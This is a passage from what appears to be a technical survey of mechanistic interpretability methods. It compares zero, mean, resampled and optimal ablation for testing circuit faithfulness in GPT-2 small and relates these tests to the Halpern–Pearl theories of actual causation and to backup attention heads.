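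Agreement with the full model changes with the policy. Combining the figures that Zhang and colleagues report for correct answers and errors gives agreement over all IOI prompts. With averages, the manual circuit agrees with GPT-2 small about 98.8% of the time and the Edge Pruning circuits about 97.5%. With donors, the order reverses, to about 90.8% and 93.0%. The change is larger on docstring prompts that the model gets right, where the manual circuit leads the EAP-IG circuit by 11.5 points with averages and trails it by 19.1 points with donors. These circuits differ in size, so the pairs would not qualify for the misranking experiments, but they show that the choice of donors for Q can affect which circuit ranks higher.

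The misranking under resampling needs a different explanation, because F and Q then come from the same kind of frozen run, and any distortion of the circuit's inputs by donor values affects both. Some of the disagreement must come from measuring F and Q on different prompts, and some from the difference between KL divergence and agreement.

KL divergence and agreement with the model's top answer can favour different circuits. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the full model gives the right one a probability of 0.55, while circuit W gives it 0.45 and circuit B gives it 0.90. KL divergence favours W, with a score of 0.02 against 0.41 for B, because W's probability is much closer to the model's. Agreement favours B, because W ranks the wrong answer first. Either measure can be reasonable, depending on whether a researcher wants to explain the model's probabilities or only which answer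 it ranks first.

Even so, the greater-than results show that zero ablation and resampling often rank circuits differently, whether or not Q is the right standard. Measured against Q, zero ablation misranked 8,595 of 16,110 pairs of rival circuits and resampling misranked 708, so zero ablation misranked at least 7,887 pairs (49%) that resampling did not. Apart from any ties, the two policies put the circuits in each of these pairs in opposite orders, so one policy must be wrong about each pair. Under any standard that ranks every pair, at least one of the policies must therefore misrank at least 24% of all 16,110 pairs. A researcher who picks a greater-than circuit by its score needs a reason for the choice of policy.

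The InterpBench models allow a check that relies less on Q, because their designers specified which components do the task. Each known circuit agrees with its model at least 97.3% of the time, so no rival can be five points better. If a comparison with a known circuit was misranked by five points or more, the known circuit must therefore have been ranked below a worse rival. This happened in 364 of 1,769 comparisons with zeros, in one with averages and in none with donors.

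The result for donors is unsurprising, since Q uses donors too. The contrast between zeros and averages is more useful, and it is evidence against using zero ablation to recognise the known circuits. One likely reason is that only zeros remove the constants that the rest of the model supplies. If a known circuit needs such a constant, its low score under zero ablation correctly indicates that the circuit can't work without the constant. Whether the component supplying the constant belongs in the circuit is the same question as whether the position edge belongs in the circuit for X-Proportion.

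## Contingencies in theories of actual causation

A theory of actual causation is an account of when one particular event, such as a lightning strike, caused another, such as a forest fire. Many of these theories test a proposed cause by changing it while holding some other variables at chosen values, which resembles freezing. Those chosen values are called a contingency. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for more than two decades about which contingencies a test may use.

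### Why a backup defeats the but-for test

Courts often use the but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, use the example of an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup assassin stands ready to do it instead. Their equations include

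B = (1 − A) × R
D = max(A, B)

A is 1 if the first assassin poisons the drink, R is 1 if the backup is ready, B is 1 if the backup poisons the drink, and D is 1 if the victim dies. In the actual case, A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. If A had been 0, B would have been 1 and the victim would still have died. The but-for test therefore implies that the first assassin's poison did not cause the death, even though it killed the victim.

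The answer changes if B is held at its actual value of 0 while A is set to 0. The victim then survives, because the backup can no longer respond to the change in A. That response was the only thing hiding D's dependence on A.

A badly chosen contingency can also make the wrong event look like a cause. If A is held at 0, the victim's death depends on whether the backup is ready, even though the backup never touched the drink. A theory therefore needs a rule that permits holding B at 0 but forbids this use of A = 0.

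### Three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential rule in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions apply to a set of variables with equations connecting them, in a context that fixes everything the equations take as given. The proposed cause is X = x, where X can be one variable or several, and the effect is φ. The notation [Y ← y] φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set Y to y, and ¬φ means that φ does not hold. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

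- **AC1:** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2:** φ depends on X under a permitted contingency.
- **AC3:** no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2. In the original, which Halpern and Pearl set out in *Causes and Explanations* (2001), the variables fall into two groups. Z contains X and the variables through which X acts, and W contains the rest. There must be an alternative value x′ for X and a setting w for W such that

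AC2(a): [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
AC2(b): [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

where z* stands for actual values. AC2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w, and w can differ from what actually happened. AC2(b) is a sufficiency clause. With the cause at its actual value, the effect must still occur under the same contingency, even if the experimenter also returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

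The sufficiency clause, AC2(b), rules out the backup assassin's readiness, R, as a cause. The death depends on R only if A is 0. But B was actually 0, and when A and B are both 0 the victim survives even though R is 1, so R does not satisfy the clause.

The revised version of *Causes and Explanations* (2005) strengthens the clause:

AC2(b), updated: [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

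The updated definition requires the effect to survive even if only part of the contingency is in place. A counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl prompted the change. One man loads a gun that a second man never fires, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the original definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in a contingency where the second man shoots and the third does not. The updated definition also requires the prisoner to die if only the third man's action changes. In that case the prisoner lives even though the first man has loaded the gun, so loading it is not a cause.

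Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, permits only actual values in the contingency and drops the sufficiency clause:

AC2(a), modified: [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

Here W can be any set of variables outside X, and w* is its actual value. Variables outside both X and W respond to the change in X as usual. Together, W, w* and the alternative value x′ form a witness to the causal claim. For the first assassin, the witness holds B at 0 and sets A to 0.

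| Proposed cause | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first assassin's poison, with a backup ready | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lightning, when a dropped match was also enough to burn the forest | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires, when another gun kills | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| An antidote in a drink that nobody poisoned | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

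To make the fire depend on the lightning alone, a test has to remove the match, which somebody actually dropped. The modified definition doesn't allow this because it restricts contingencies to actual values. Under this definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only a part of it.

Another problem with the two earlier versions is that their results can depend on which values a variable can take. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 was enough to kill the fish. If A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, B is not a cause of the deaths. If A could also have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, B is a cause. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause in either case. An attention head's output varies continuously, so under the earlier versions, causal claims about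 a transformer would depend on which of the head's possible outputs a test may use.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified definition to neural networks, but only to their inputs. Its method searches for the input features that caused a prediction, using contingencies that hold other features at their actual values. In 68.7% of the test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. The method worked for up to 28 variables within three minutes per case. An exhaustive search of this kind over the tens of thousands of connections in GPT-2 small is computationally infeasible.

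### Active routes and normal contingencies

In 2001, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a test for whether X is a cause of Y. The test takes one causal path from X to Y, holds every variable off the path at its actual value, and changes X. If Y changes, the path is an active route and X is a cause of Y. In the poisoning example, the direct route from the first assassin to the death is active because the test holds B at its actual value, 0.

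Testing one route at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a switch turns on two lamps, either of which is enough to light a room. Turning the switch off makes the room dark, but neither route is active, because each test holds the other lamp on. Halpern gives an example like this as an objection to Hitchcock's test. Hitchcock also considered a weaker test, in which variables off the route can take any values in a "redundancy range", meaning values that leave everything on the route as it actually was. The second lamp can then be off, so the switch counts as a cause.

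That requirement can also be too strict. Halpern and Pearl describe a measure that passes if at least one of two people votes for it. Both vote for it, and a machine records a total of 2. If one vote changes, the total falls to 1. The total is on the other voter's causal route to the outcome, so a variable on that route has changed even though the measure still passes. Halpern and Pearl therefore require only that the final effect still occur under the contingency. A faithfulness test similarly allows components inside a circuit to take abnormal values as long as the output stays close to the full model's.

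A different problem arises when a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Let one variable be 1 if there is no poison and another be 1 if there is an antidote. Survival is then the maximum of the two, which is also the equation for a forest that burns if there is lightning or a match. Most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire but would not call the antidote a cause of survival, so no definition that uses only the equations can match both judgements.

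Halpern and Hitchcock respond by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. A world here is a complete assignment of values to the model's variables, and it does not have to obey the equations. They add a requirement to AC2(a):

s(X = x′, W = w) ⪰ s(actual)

The world in which the test changes X and imposes the contingency, called the witness, must be at least as normal as the actual world. The witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. Poisoning a drink is abnormal, so this world fails the requirement and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already combined the Halpern–Pearl definition with a theory of defaults. The later version also allows for worlds whose normality can't be compared, and it grades causes by the normality of their best witnesses.

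"Normal" can refer to what happens most often, what people ought to do, or how a mechanism is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that people may rank worlds differently and so disagree about causes, but they regard the equations as objective once someone has chosen suitable variables.

Normality matters even when a contingency contains only actual values. In another of their examples, one bodyguard adds an antidote, and a second adds poison only because the antidote is already there. Removing the antidote while holding the poison at its actual value kills the victim, so the antidote is a cause of survival under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. But the second bodyguard would not have added poison without the antidote. A transformer could have the same structure if one head's output caused a second head to suppress that output. Removing the first head while holding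 the second at its clean value would leave the second head suppressing an output that is no longer there, a state the model might never reach by itself.

### The faithfulness test as a sufficiency clause

An actual-cause test changes the proposed cause and holds other things fixed. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit running on the clean prompt and changes everything else. In the notation above, let X be the prompt as the circuit reads it, with x for the clean prompt and x′ for the corrupted one. Let Z be the circuit, W the complement and w the substitute values. The faithfulness test is then a run with

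[X ← x, W ← w]

Running the circuit on the clean prompt with the complement fixed at its substitute values is one of the interventions in AC2(b), the sufficiency clause. If the substitutes come from the corrupted run, freezing the whole model at them gives the same output as [X ← x′, W ← w], the intervention in AC2(a). The numerator of the normalised score, m(C) − m(∅), is then the difference between the results of these two interventions. It measures how much the output changes when the circuit runs on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one, with the complement fixed throughout.

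The modified definition might seem to offer a simple policy for the complement, which is to freeze it at its actual values, those of the clean run. But this makes the test empty. Number the model's nodes so that each reads only the prompt and earlier nodes. In the clean run, node i has the value

a_i* = f_i(x, a_1*, …, a_(i−1)*)

Now freeze every node outside the circuit at its clean value. The first node either has its clean value because the experimenter set it or computes that value from the clean prompt. If all the nodes before node i have their clean values, node i also has its clean value, whether the experimenter set it or the model computed it. By induction every node keeps its clean value, and so

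F(x) = M(x)

The argument holds whichever nodes are in the circuit, so even a random or empty circuit scores 100%, with a KL divergence of 0 and complete agreement. The normalised score is undefined, as it was for the clean-prompt mean in the earlier example. The same proof works for edges, since every frozen edge carries the signal it would have carried anyway.

Halpern and Pearl point out that AC2(b), the sufficiency clause, holds automatically when a contingency only freezes variables at their actual values. This is why Halpern could drop the clause in 2015. Researchers who test circuits can't drop it, because a faithfulness score is supposed to measure sufficiency. They have to give the rest of the model non-actual values, and the modified definition doesn't specify which ones. The definition applies more directly to the opposite experiment, in which the researcher freezes the circuit.

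A faithfulness test is also weaker than the updated clause, which must hold for every subset of the contingency and every way of returning variables in Z to their actual values. If the variables are the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, checking the clause for a single choice of w would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, or about 10⁴³. A standard faithfulness test consists of one of these runs, although some researchers test many subsets.

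### Three models with two components

Three invented models show how the structure of a model affects both kinds of test. In each, r is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, A = r, and the proposed circuit contains only A. The models differ in B and in how they compute the output Y:

- **Both active:** B = r and Y = max(A, B).
- **Backup:** B = r(1 − A) and Y = max(A, B).
- **Constant:** B = 1 and Y = min(A, B).

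When A and B are each 0 or 1, their maximum means "A or B" and their minimum means "A and B". All three models output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the circuit's score with B frozen at each substitute value, shown in brackets. The mean is over both prompts.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 100% (1) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0.5) |
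| Backup | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Constant | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 0% (0) | 100% (1) |

The clean column is 100% by the proof above, so it gives no information about A. In the other columns, the circuit gets a perfect score in both "or" models, whatever the substitute value. As with the two parallel sub-circuits that Wang and colleagues describe, the score doesn't show that B could also produce the output.

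In the model with both components active, a circuit containing only B would also score 100%. This case has the same structure as the fire with lightning and a match. Under the original and updated definitions, A is a cause of the output, with B = 0 as the contingency. Under the modified definition, only A and B together are a cause.

In the backup model, suppose a researcher proposes B alone as the circuit and freezes A at 0. B then switches on and outputs 1, so the circuit scores 100%, although B did nothing in the clean run. The same run is also a but-for test of A, and A looks unnecessary even though it produced the output in the clean run. If A is instead frozen at its mean of 0.5, B and Y are both 0.5. The score for B is then 50%, or 0 after normalisation, because the frozen model outputs 0.5 without any contribution from B.

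The Halpern–Pearl sufficiency clause would rule out B as the explanation. The clause requires the output to stay the same when B is returned to its actual value of 0 while A is also 0, but the output changes. Standard faithfulness tests have no such step. They let the circuit's components recompute their values, so a backup can switch on.

An experimenter can tell the two "or" models apart by setting A to 0 twice, once letting B respond and once holding B at its clean value. The table shows how much of the output remains in each case.

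| Model | B responds | B held at its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 100% | 100% |
| Backup | 100% | 0% |
| Constant | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column is the modified Halpern–Pearl test. It identifies A as a cause in the backup model, where the but-for test fails.

In the constant model, if B can be 0, then B = 1 is a but-for cause of the output, as A = 1 is, and a circuit without B leaves out a cause. If B can only be 1, no contingency can change it. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar choice about oxygen and fire. A modeller who takes oxygen for granted can leave it in the background, where it can't be a cause, but someone studying fires on Mount Everest might make it a variable. Zero ablation makes B a variable, while the other three policies in the table leave it in the background. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's approach, B could be a variable and still not count as a cause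 if a world with B = 0 were less normal than the actual one.

Halpern and Pearl also define a strong cause, for which the effect must occur under every setting of W. With B in W, A is not a strong cause in the constant model, because setting B to 0 prevents the output. They consider this standard too demanding where it differs from their ordinary definition.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the philosophical terms for these structures to neural networks. In overdetermination, several causes are active at once and each is enough alone, as in the model with both components active. In preemption, one cause acts and prevents a backup from acting. Mueller classifies backup name movers as preemption, along with the "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a model compensate when an earlier one is removed.

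In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to an effect, so removing one measurably changes it. But two neurons could come close to overdetermination if they fed a third whose response levelled off. Either one could drive the third almost to its limit, so removing just one would barely change the third neuron's response.

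According to Mueller, removing components one at a time reveals the acting cause in a case of preemption but not its backup. But this method reveals the acting cause only if the backup compensates partially, as it does in GPT-2 small. In the two-component backup model, the backup compensates completely, so removing either A or B alone changes nothing and the method finds neither.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures that compensation. Zeroing the three main name mover heads lowered the logit difference on IOI prompts only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then zeroed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which is the contingency that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition would use. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The total loss was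 0.85, about three times the 0.28 lost in the but-for test.

The control makes this result less decisive. Holding eight random heads at their intact outputs caused an average loss of 0.27, with wide variation (±0.37), so a loss of 0.57 is not far outside what random heads can produce. Holding eight heads that the researchers' own method selected gave a clearer result, a loss of 0.90.

That method removes each head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then ranks heads by how much larger their effect on the output is in the second case. The researchers compared it with ranking heads only by their effect in the otherwise intact model, and repeated both with four kinds of substitute value. The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

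| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect with the name movers present | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth in effect after removing them | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Removing the name movers first improves the ranking by at least 0.22 under every kind of value, while changing the value alters the ranking by at most 0.15, whether or not the name movers are removed first. For finding these backups, then, the choice of heads to remove matters more than the choice of value that replaces them. The heads also have to be the right ones, since removing other sets of three that did similar damage gave an average score of only 0.40.

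This evidence is limited because none of the four values came from a matched corrupted prompt, which could insert a competing name. The scores also look better than a researcher's shortlist would, since only four of the eight known backups ranked among the top eight heads when the values were zeros. Finally, Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers, so a method that uses the same step has an advantage.

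Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the stream's size, so removing a head also changes the scale of what later components read. Holding the scaling factors at their clean values as well improved the ranking further, raising the score under zero ablation from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Some of the apparent compensation by other heads had therefore come from rescaling.

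Whether clean-value freezing exposes a backup can depend on how the researcher divides the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that uses a small model whose output is proportional to

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is not, and b is the backup's activation, which is always 1. With the main component present, removing b has no effect, so no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can distinguish b from an irrelevant component with the same activation. Holding b at its clean value of 1 does not help either, because the output remains 1 after the main component is gone. What was inactive in the clean run is the product (1 − q)b, and a test has to hold that product at 0. Halpern makes the general point that the modified definition works only if the model includes a variable whose actual value shows which mechanism was at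 work. In GPT-2 small the backup heads' own outputs change, so holding those outputs fixed is enough to reveal at least part of the compensation.

A circuit can need a backup to be complete even when the backup is not an actual cause of the output. In the two-component model, an idle backup is not a cause under any version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. But if A is removed, the full model still outputs 1 and the circuit containing only A outputs 0, so the circuit is incomplete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this gap in GPT-2 small by comparing how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, by 0.24 after the researchers added the eight heads their method selected, and by 0.50 after they added random heads.

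An account of what produced the answer could therefore leave out a fully idle backup, but an account of how the model responds to damage would have to include it. The real backup heads are only partly idle, because they already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference when the name movers are working.

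## Whether any substitute value is a principled contingency

The Halpern–Pearl definitions don't specify which non-actual values the complement should have, and rankings by normality can differ between people. Interpretability researchers give other reasons for preferring particular substitute values. Most of these reasons are based on one of four requirements. The list combines their arguments and does not come from any single paper.

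### Four requirements

1. Realism: some input produces each value.
2. Compatibility: the values fit with one another and with the circuit's own activations.
3. Independence: the experimenter does not choose the values by looking at the result under test.
4. Relevance: the values answer a question that the experimenter stated in advance.

Realism matters because training fitted the model's components to the values they actually receive, so a component's response to any other value may be a poor guide to how it normally works. But an unrealistic value can be harmless. If a later component multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, then adding to h any vector v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that such a change doesn't undermine a claim about the multiplication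 as a whole, though it could undermine a claim about the individual products within it.

Compatibility is a separate requirement because values that are each realistic can combine into an unrealistic state. Grant and colleagues imagine a model that represents one class of inputs by points inside a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, the rightmost point has horizontal coordinate r and the topmost point has vertical coordinate r. A point with both coordinates is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. Real inputs produce each coordinate but never both together. The same can happen with almost any shape; the exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

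No useful substitute can be fully compatible with the circuit's input. A deterministic model has exactly one set of activations for each prompt, so when the circuit reads the clean prompt, only the clean values are fully compatible. Freezing the complement at those values gives every circuit a perfect score. Compatibility therefore has to be a matter of degree. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any intervention creates a combination of activations that no input produces. They are less concerned about this than about spoofing, the insertion of false information.

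Without independence, a score partly measures the search for good values. Clean values are the extreme case, because they already contain the model's answer. Choosing a policy after seeing the scores also violates independence, even if each policy is reasonable. The manual IOI circuit scored 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with donors, so a researcher who tried both and reported only one could make the circuit look either strong or mediocre.

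A low score is relevant evidence against a circuit only if the circuit was supposed to work under the conditions the intervention creates. There must also be a reason, apart from the intervention, to ask what happens under those conditions. Zero ablation shows what happens when everything else is set to zero, which is of interest only if there is already a reason to care about zero.

### Zero: building the behaviour from nothing

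The case for zero ablation is roughly this:

1. A complete explanation of a behaviour includes everything that produces it.
2. A component whose output is zero contributes nothing.
3. So a circuit that still works when every other output is zero contains everything that produces the behaviour.

The main objection to zero ablation is that adding nothing to the residual stream is different from giving later components no information. Li and Subramani see no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Zero can be arbitrary, because rewriting a model can change the result of zero ablation without changing what the model does. Suppose one component outputs a and a later one computes g(a). If the first component instead outputs a′ = a + k, for any constant k, and the later one computes g(a′ − k), the model gives the same output on every prompt. But zero ablation gives g(0) in the original and g(−k) in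 the rewritten version. Mean ablation gives g(E[a]) in both, because the mean also shifts by k. Donor values and optimal constants shift in the same way.

This problem arises in practice with attention heads. The last step in a head multiplies an internal vector by a matrix and adds a constant, b_O. Li and Janson replace the internal vector, so when they set it to zero, the head still writes b_O to the residual stream. Zeroing the head's final output would remove b_O as well. Both procedures are zero ablation, but they can give different results.

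"From nothing" is also an exaggeration. The circuit keeps its own weights and constants, along with any components that the experimenter exempted from freezing.

Zero is easier to defend as a substitute value where it already means that something is absent. Mueller considers zero ablation generally unprincipled but makes an exception for units whose default value is 0, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are 0 on any given prompt. Another case is dropout, a training method that sets random parts of a model to zero. According to Li and Janson, zero comes to signal a missing component in a model trained this way. But retraining a model with dropout produces a different model, which probably spreads the same work over more components, making circuits harder to isolate.

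Zero ablation is therefore a clear test for an ordinary attention head, but it uses a value that the rest of the model may never have received. The test is useful to someone who wants the circuit to include every constant the behaviour depends on, as in the X-Proportion example. Even then, a low score could mean either that the circuit lacks something or that the zeros disrupted its computation.

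### Mean: keeping the background

Mean ablation has a different rationale:

1. Every task takes some facts about the prompt as given.
2. In a suitable set of prompts, those facts stay the same and the information that the task depends on varies.
3. Averaging over the set keeps what stays the same and removes what varies.
4. So mean ablation tests whether the circuit can do the task, given its background.

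If every prompt is Python code, for example, a component that detects Python has much the same output throughout. A circuit can leave that component out if omitted components are set to their average outputs, but might need it if they are set to zero.

The third step is true of a constant added to an activation, but not of every constant property. Suppose a component outputs the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ depends on the prompt and is spread evenly around the circle. Every output is at a distance of 1 from the centre, but the average output is the centre itself, (0, 0). A later component that responded to this distance would normally receive 1 on every prompt, but would receive 0 under mean ablation. Mean ablation therefore removes a property that never varied and replaces the component's output with one that no prompt produces.

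A small network that Grant and colleagues use for a different purpose shows how much damage this can do. Its input is four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and its score is

s = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + max(0, h₂ − 0.5) + max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. The two class-A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0), which scores 0.25, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which scores 0.5. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0, so the network assigns it to class B even though it classifies both inputs correctly. Every other point on the line between the two inputs gets a positive score.

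Grant and colleagues built the network to show that averages can also produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They subtract the class-B average from the class-A average and add the difference to a class-B input, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5 and so counts as class A. All of that score comes from the third term, which is 0 on every real input in either class. The intervention appears to confirm that the difference encodes the class, but it works through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

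*Causal scrubbing* objects that zeros and averages take a model outside its usual range "in an unprincipled manner". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends averages against this and two related objections. It argues that leaving the usual range matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen nodes, and should then hurt performance much more often than help it. Averages may also affect the score unpredictably, but these effects too should usually make a circuit look worse. Finally, averaging could remove variation that the model needs. To reduce this risk, the researchers also freeze the circuit itself and check that performance collapses.

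The first two replies work better for a circuit that a researcher proposed before the test than for one found by a search under mean ablation. A search tests many subsets and keeps the best, so it can select the rare ones whose scores happen to benefit from unusual values. Freezing the circuit doesn't rule this out, because a model can depend on nodes that behave differently when everything else is set to its average. Averages can raise a score, as they did for the Edge Pruning circuits on IOI.

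Mean ablation also needs a stated set of prompts, which determines what counts as background. Arora and colleagues use the same dataset for the averages as for the faithfulness score, so the background is whatever their test prompts have in common. IOI prompts also differ in length, and if only one prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own clean value. Li and Janson avoid this by taking one average over all the positions from the end of the shortest prompt onwards.

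### Resampled and corrupted-run values: staying with real activations

The case for values from other prompts starts from realism:

1. Components respond normally only to values that they normally receive.
2. An activation from another prompt is such a value.
3. A matched corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only in the information that the task depends on.
4. So corrupted-run values remove that information and leave everything else as it normally is.

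Justifying random donors requires only the first two premises. Random donors meet the realism requirement by definition, but their compatibility depends on how the experimenter draws them. If one donor supplies the whole complement, the frozen values are compatible with one another because they come from a single run, but they can still be incompatible with the circuit, which is processing the clean prompt. If each component has its own donor, the frozen values can also be incompatible with one another.

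The amount of conflict depends partly on how similar the prompts are. Li and Janson's greater-than prompts share one template, so a donor differs only in the event and the years. Their IOI prompts come from several templates, so a donor may have a different word at nearly every position. They attribute to this difference their finding that random donors did relatively little damage on greater-than and much more on IOI.

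Values from a corrupted run match the clean prompt more closely, but they also push the model towards a particular wrong answer when the corrupted prompt has a definite answer of its own, as in the test of the sports circuit.

Values taken from a real run can make a circuit score higher or lower than zeros do. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe resample ablation as giving an upper bound on how well a circuit can perform by itself. That fits their copying results, where circuits did much worse with zeros than with corrupted-run values, but it is not true in general. Suppose the logit difference is 2(s + b), where s = 1 comes from the circuit and b comes from the rest of the model. If b is 0.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, the circuit gives 2 when b is set to zero and only 1 when b is set to its corrupted value.

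A defender of corrupted-run values could accept this and say that the test is meant to be demanding. It checks whether the circuit's information can outweigh contrary information from the rest of the model. Success is fairly good evidence that the circuit carries a strong signal. Failure is harder to interpret, because the circuit's signal may be correct but weak.

The third premise also depends on the choice of prompt pairs. In one task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the model reads Python code and must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name changes from pair to pair. Corrupted-run values therefore leave the correct name in the complement, so a circuit can score well without the components that copy the name to the end of the prompt. Using values averaged over many pairs would remove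 the name. In early experiments, the researchers found it much easier to get good scores with corrupted-run values, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

Some tasks have no obvious matched prompt. Li and Janson give the example of studying the word "not" by comparing "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word moves everything after it by one position, so the donor supplies its activation for "a" where the clean prompt has "city". Giving the same directions in a different order or misspelling a word causes similar problems. Good pairs will probably become harder to find as researchers turn to broader behaviours in ordinary text.

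### Optimal ablation: the best the model could do without the part

Li and Janson derive optimal ablation from a question: how well could the model have performed without this component? Their reasoning is:

1. A model without the component gets no information about the prompt from it, so the substitute must be independent of the prompt.
2. If two substitutes both meet that condition and one does more damage, the extra damage comes from the substitute and not from the component's absence.
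3. So the right measure of the component's importance is the smallest loss that any such substitute allows.
4. A constant achieves this smallest loss.

The last step has a short proof. Let

g(c) = E_x[L(M(x | do(a = c)), M(x))]

be the average loss from freezing the activation at the constant c, and let a* be the constant that minimises g. Any total ablation draws its substitute ã from some distribution that does not depend on x. Because ã and x are independent, we can average over x first and then over ã:

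average loss = E_ã[g(ã)] ≥ g(a*)

The inequality holds because g(ã) is at least g(a*) for every possible ã. Zero and the mean are special cases in which ã is constant. The proof also covers an entire complement if a is the full list of frozen activations. It does not cover corrupted-run values, which depend on the prompt.

The table gives fuller results from Li and Janson's single-component tests on IOI. The second column gives the optimal loss as a percentage of the loss under each policy, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each policy's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from corrupted-prompt values, where 1 is perfect agreement.

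| Substitute | Optimal loss as a share of this policy's loss | Average loss (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with corrupted-prompt values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Random donor | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

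For the median component, optimal constants and corrupted-prompt values do almost the same damage. But the average loss is more than eight times as high with corrupted-prompt values, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. This may be because heads that write names to the output insert a wrong name when their values come from a corrupted prompt.

Li and Janson regard corrupted-prompt values as the best earlier way to measure information loss when suitable prompts exist. The correlation of 0.907 suggests that optimal constants give a similar ranking without matched prompts. This supports using optimal constants if one already trusts corrupted-prompt values, but it can't show that either ranking is correct.

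The most serious objection concerns independence. The experimenter chooses the constants to bring the frozen model's output as close as possible to the full model's, which is also what a faithfulness score measures. Another invented model shows what can go wrong. Components A and E both output 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, b outputs 0 on both, and the model's output is

y = A + max(0, E + b − 10)

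The second term is 0 on both prompts, so the model relies entirely on A. Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit made up of E and the component that computes the second term. Freezing A and b at their averages, 2 and 0, gives the same output, y = 2, on both prompts. But freezing A at 0 and b at 10 gives y = E, which matches the full model. The circuit then gets a perfect score, even though the model never uses this mechanism and b never takes the value 10.

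Testing on new prompts of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because the constants would work just as well there. The constants are not unique either, since A = 1 and b = 9 also give a perfect match and so reach the same minimum loss.

Gradient descent would probably miss these constants if it started from the averages, as Li and Janson's usually does. Small changes to b have no effect while E + b stays below 10, so the gradient is zero and b doesn't move. The practical method may therefore be safer than the definition. But when it misses the true minimum, the proof that optimal ablation does the least damage no longer applies to its result.

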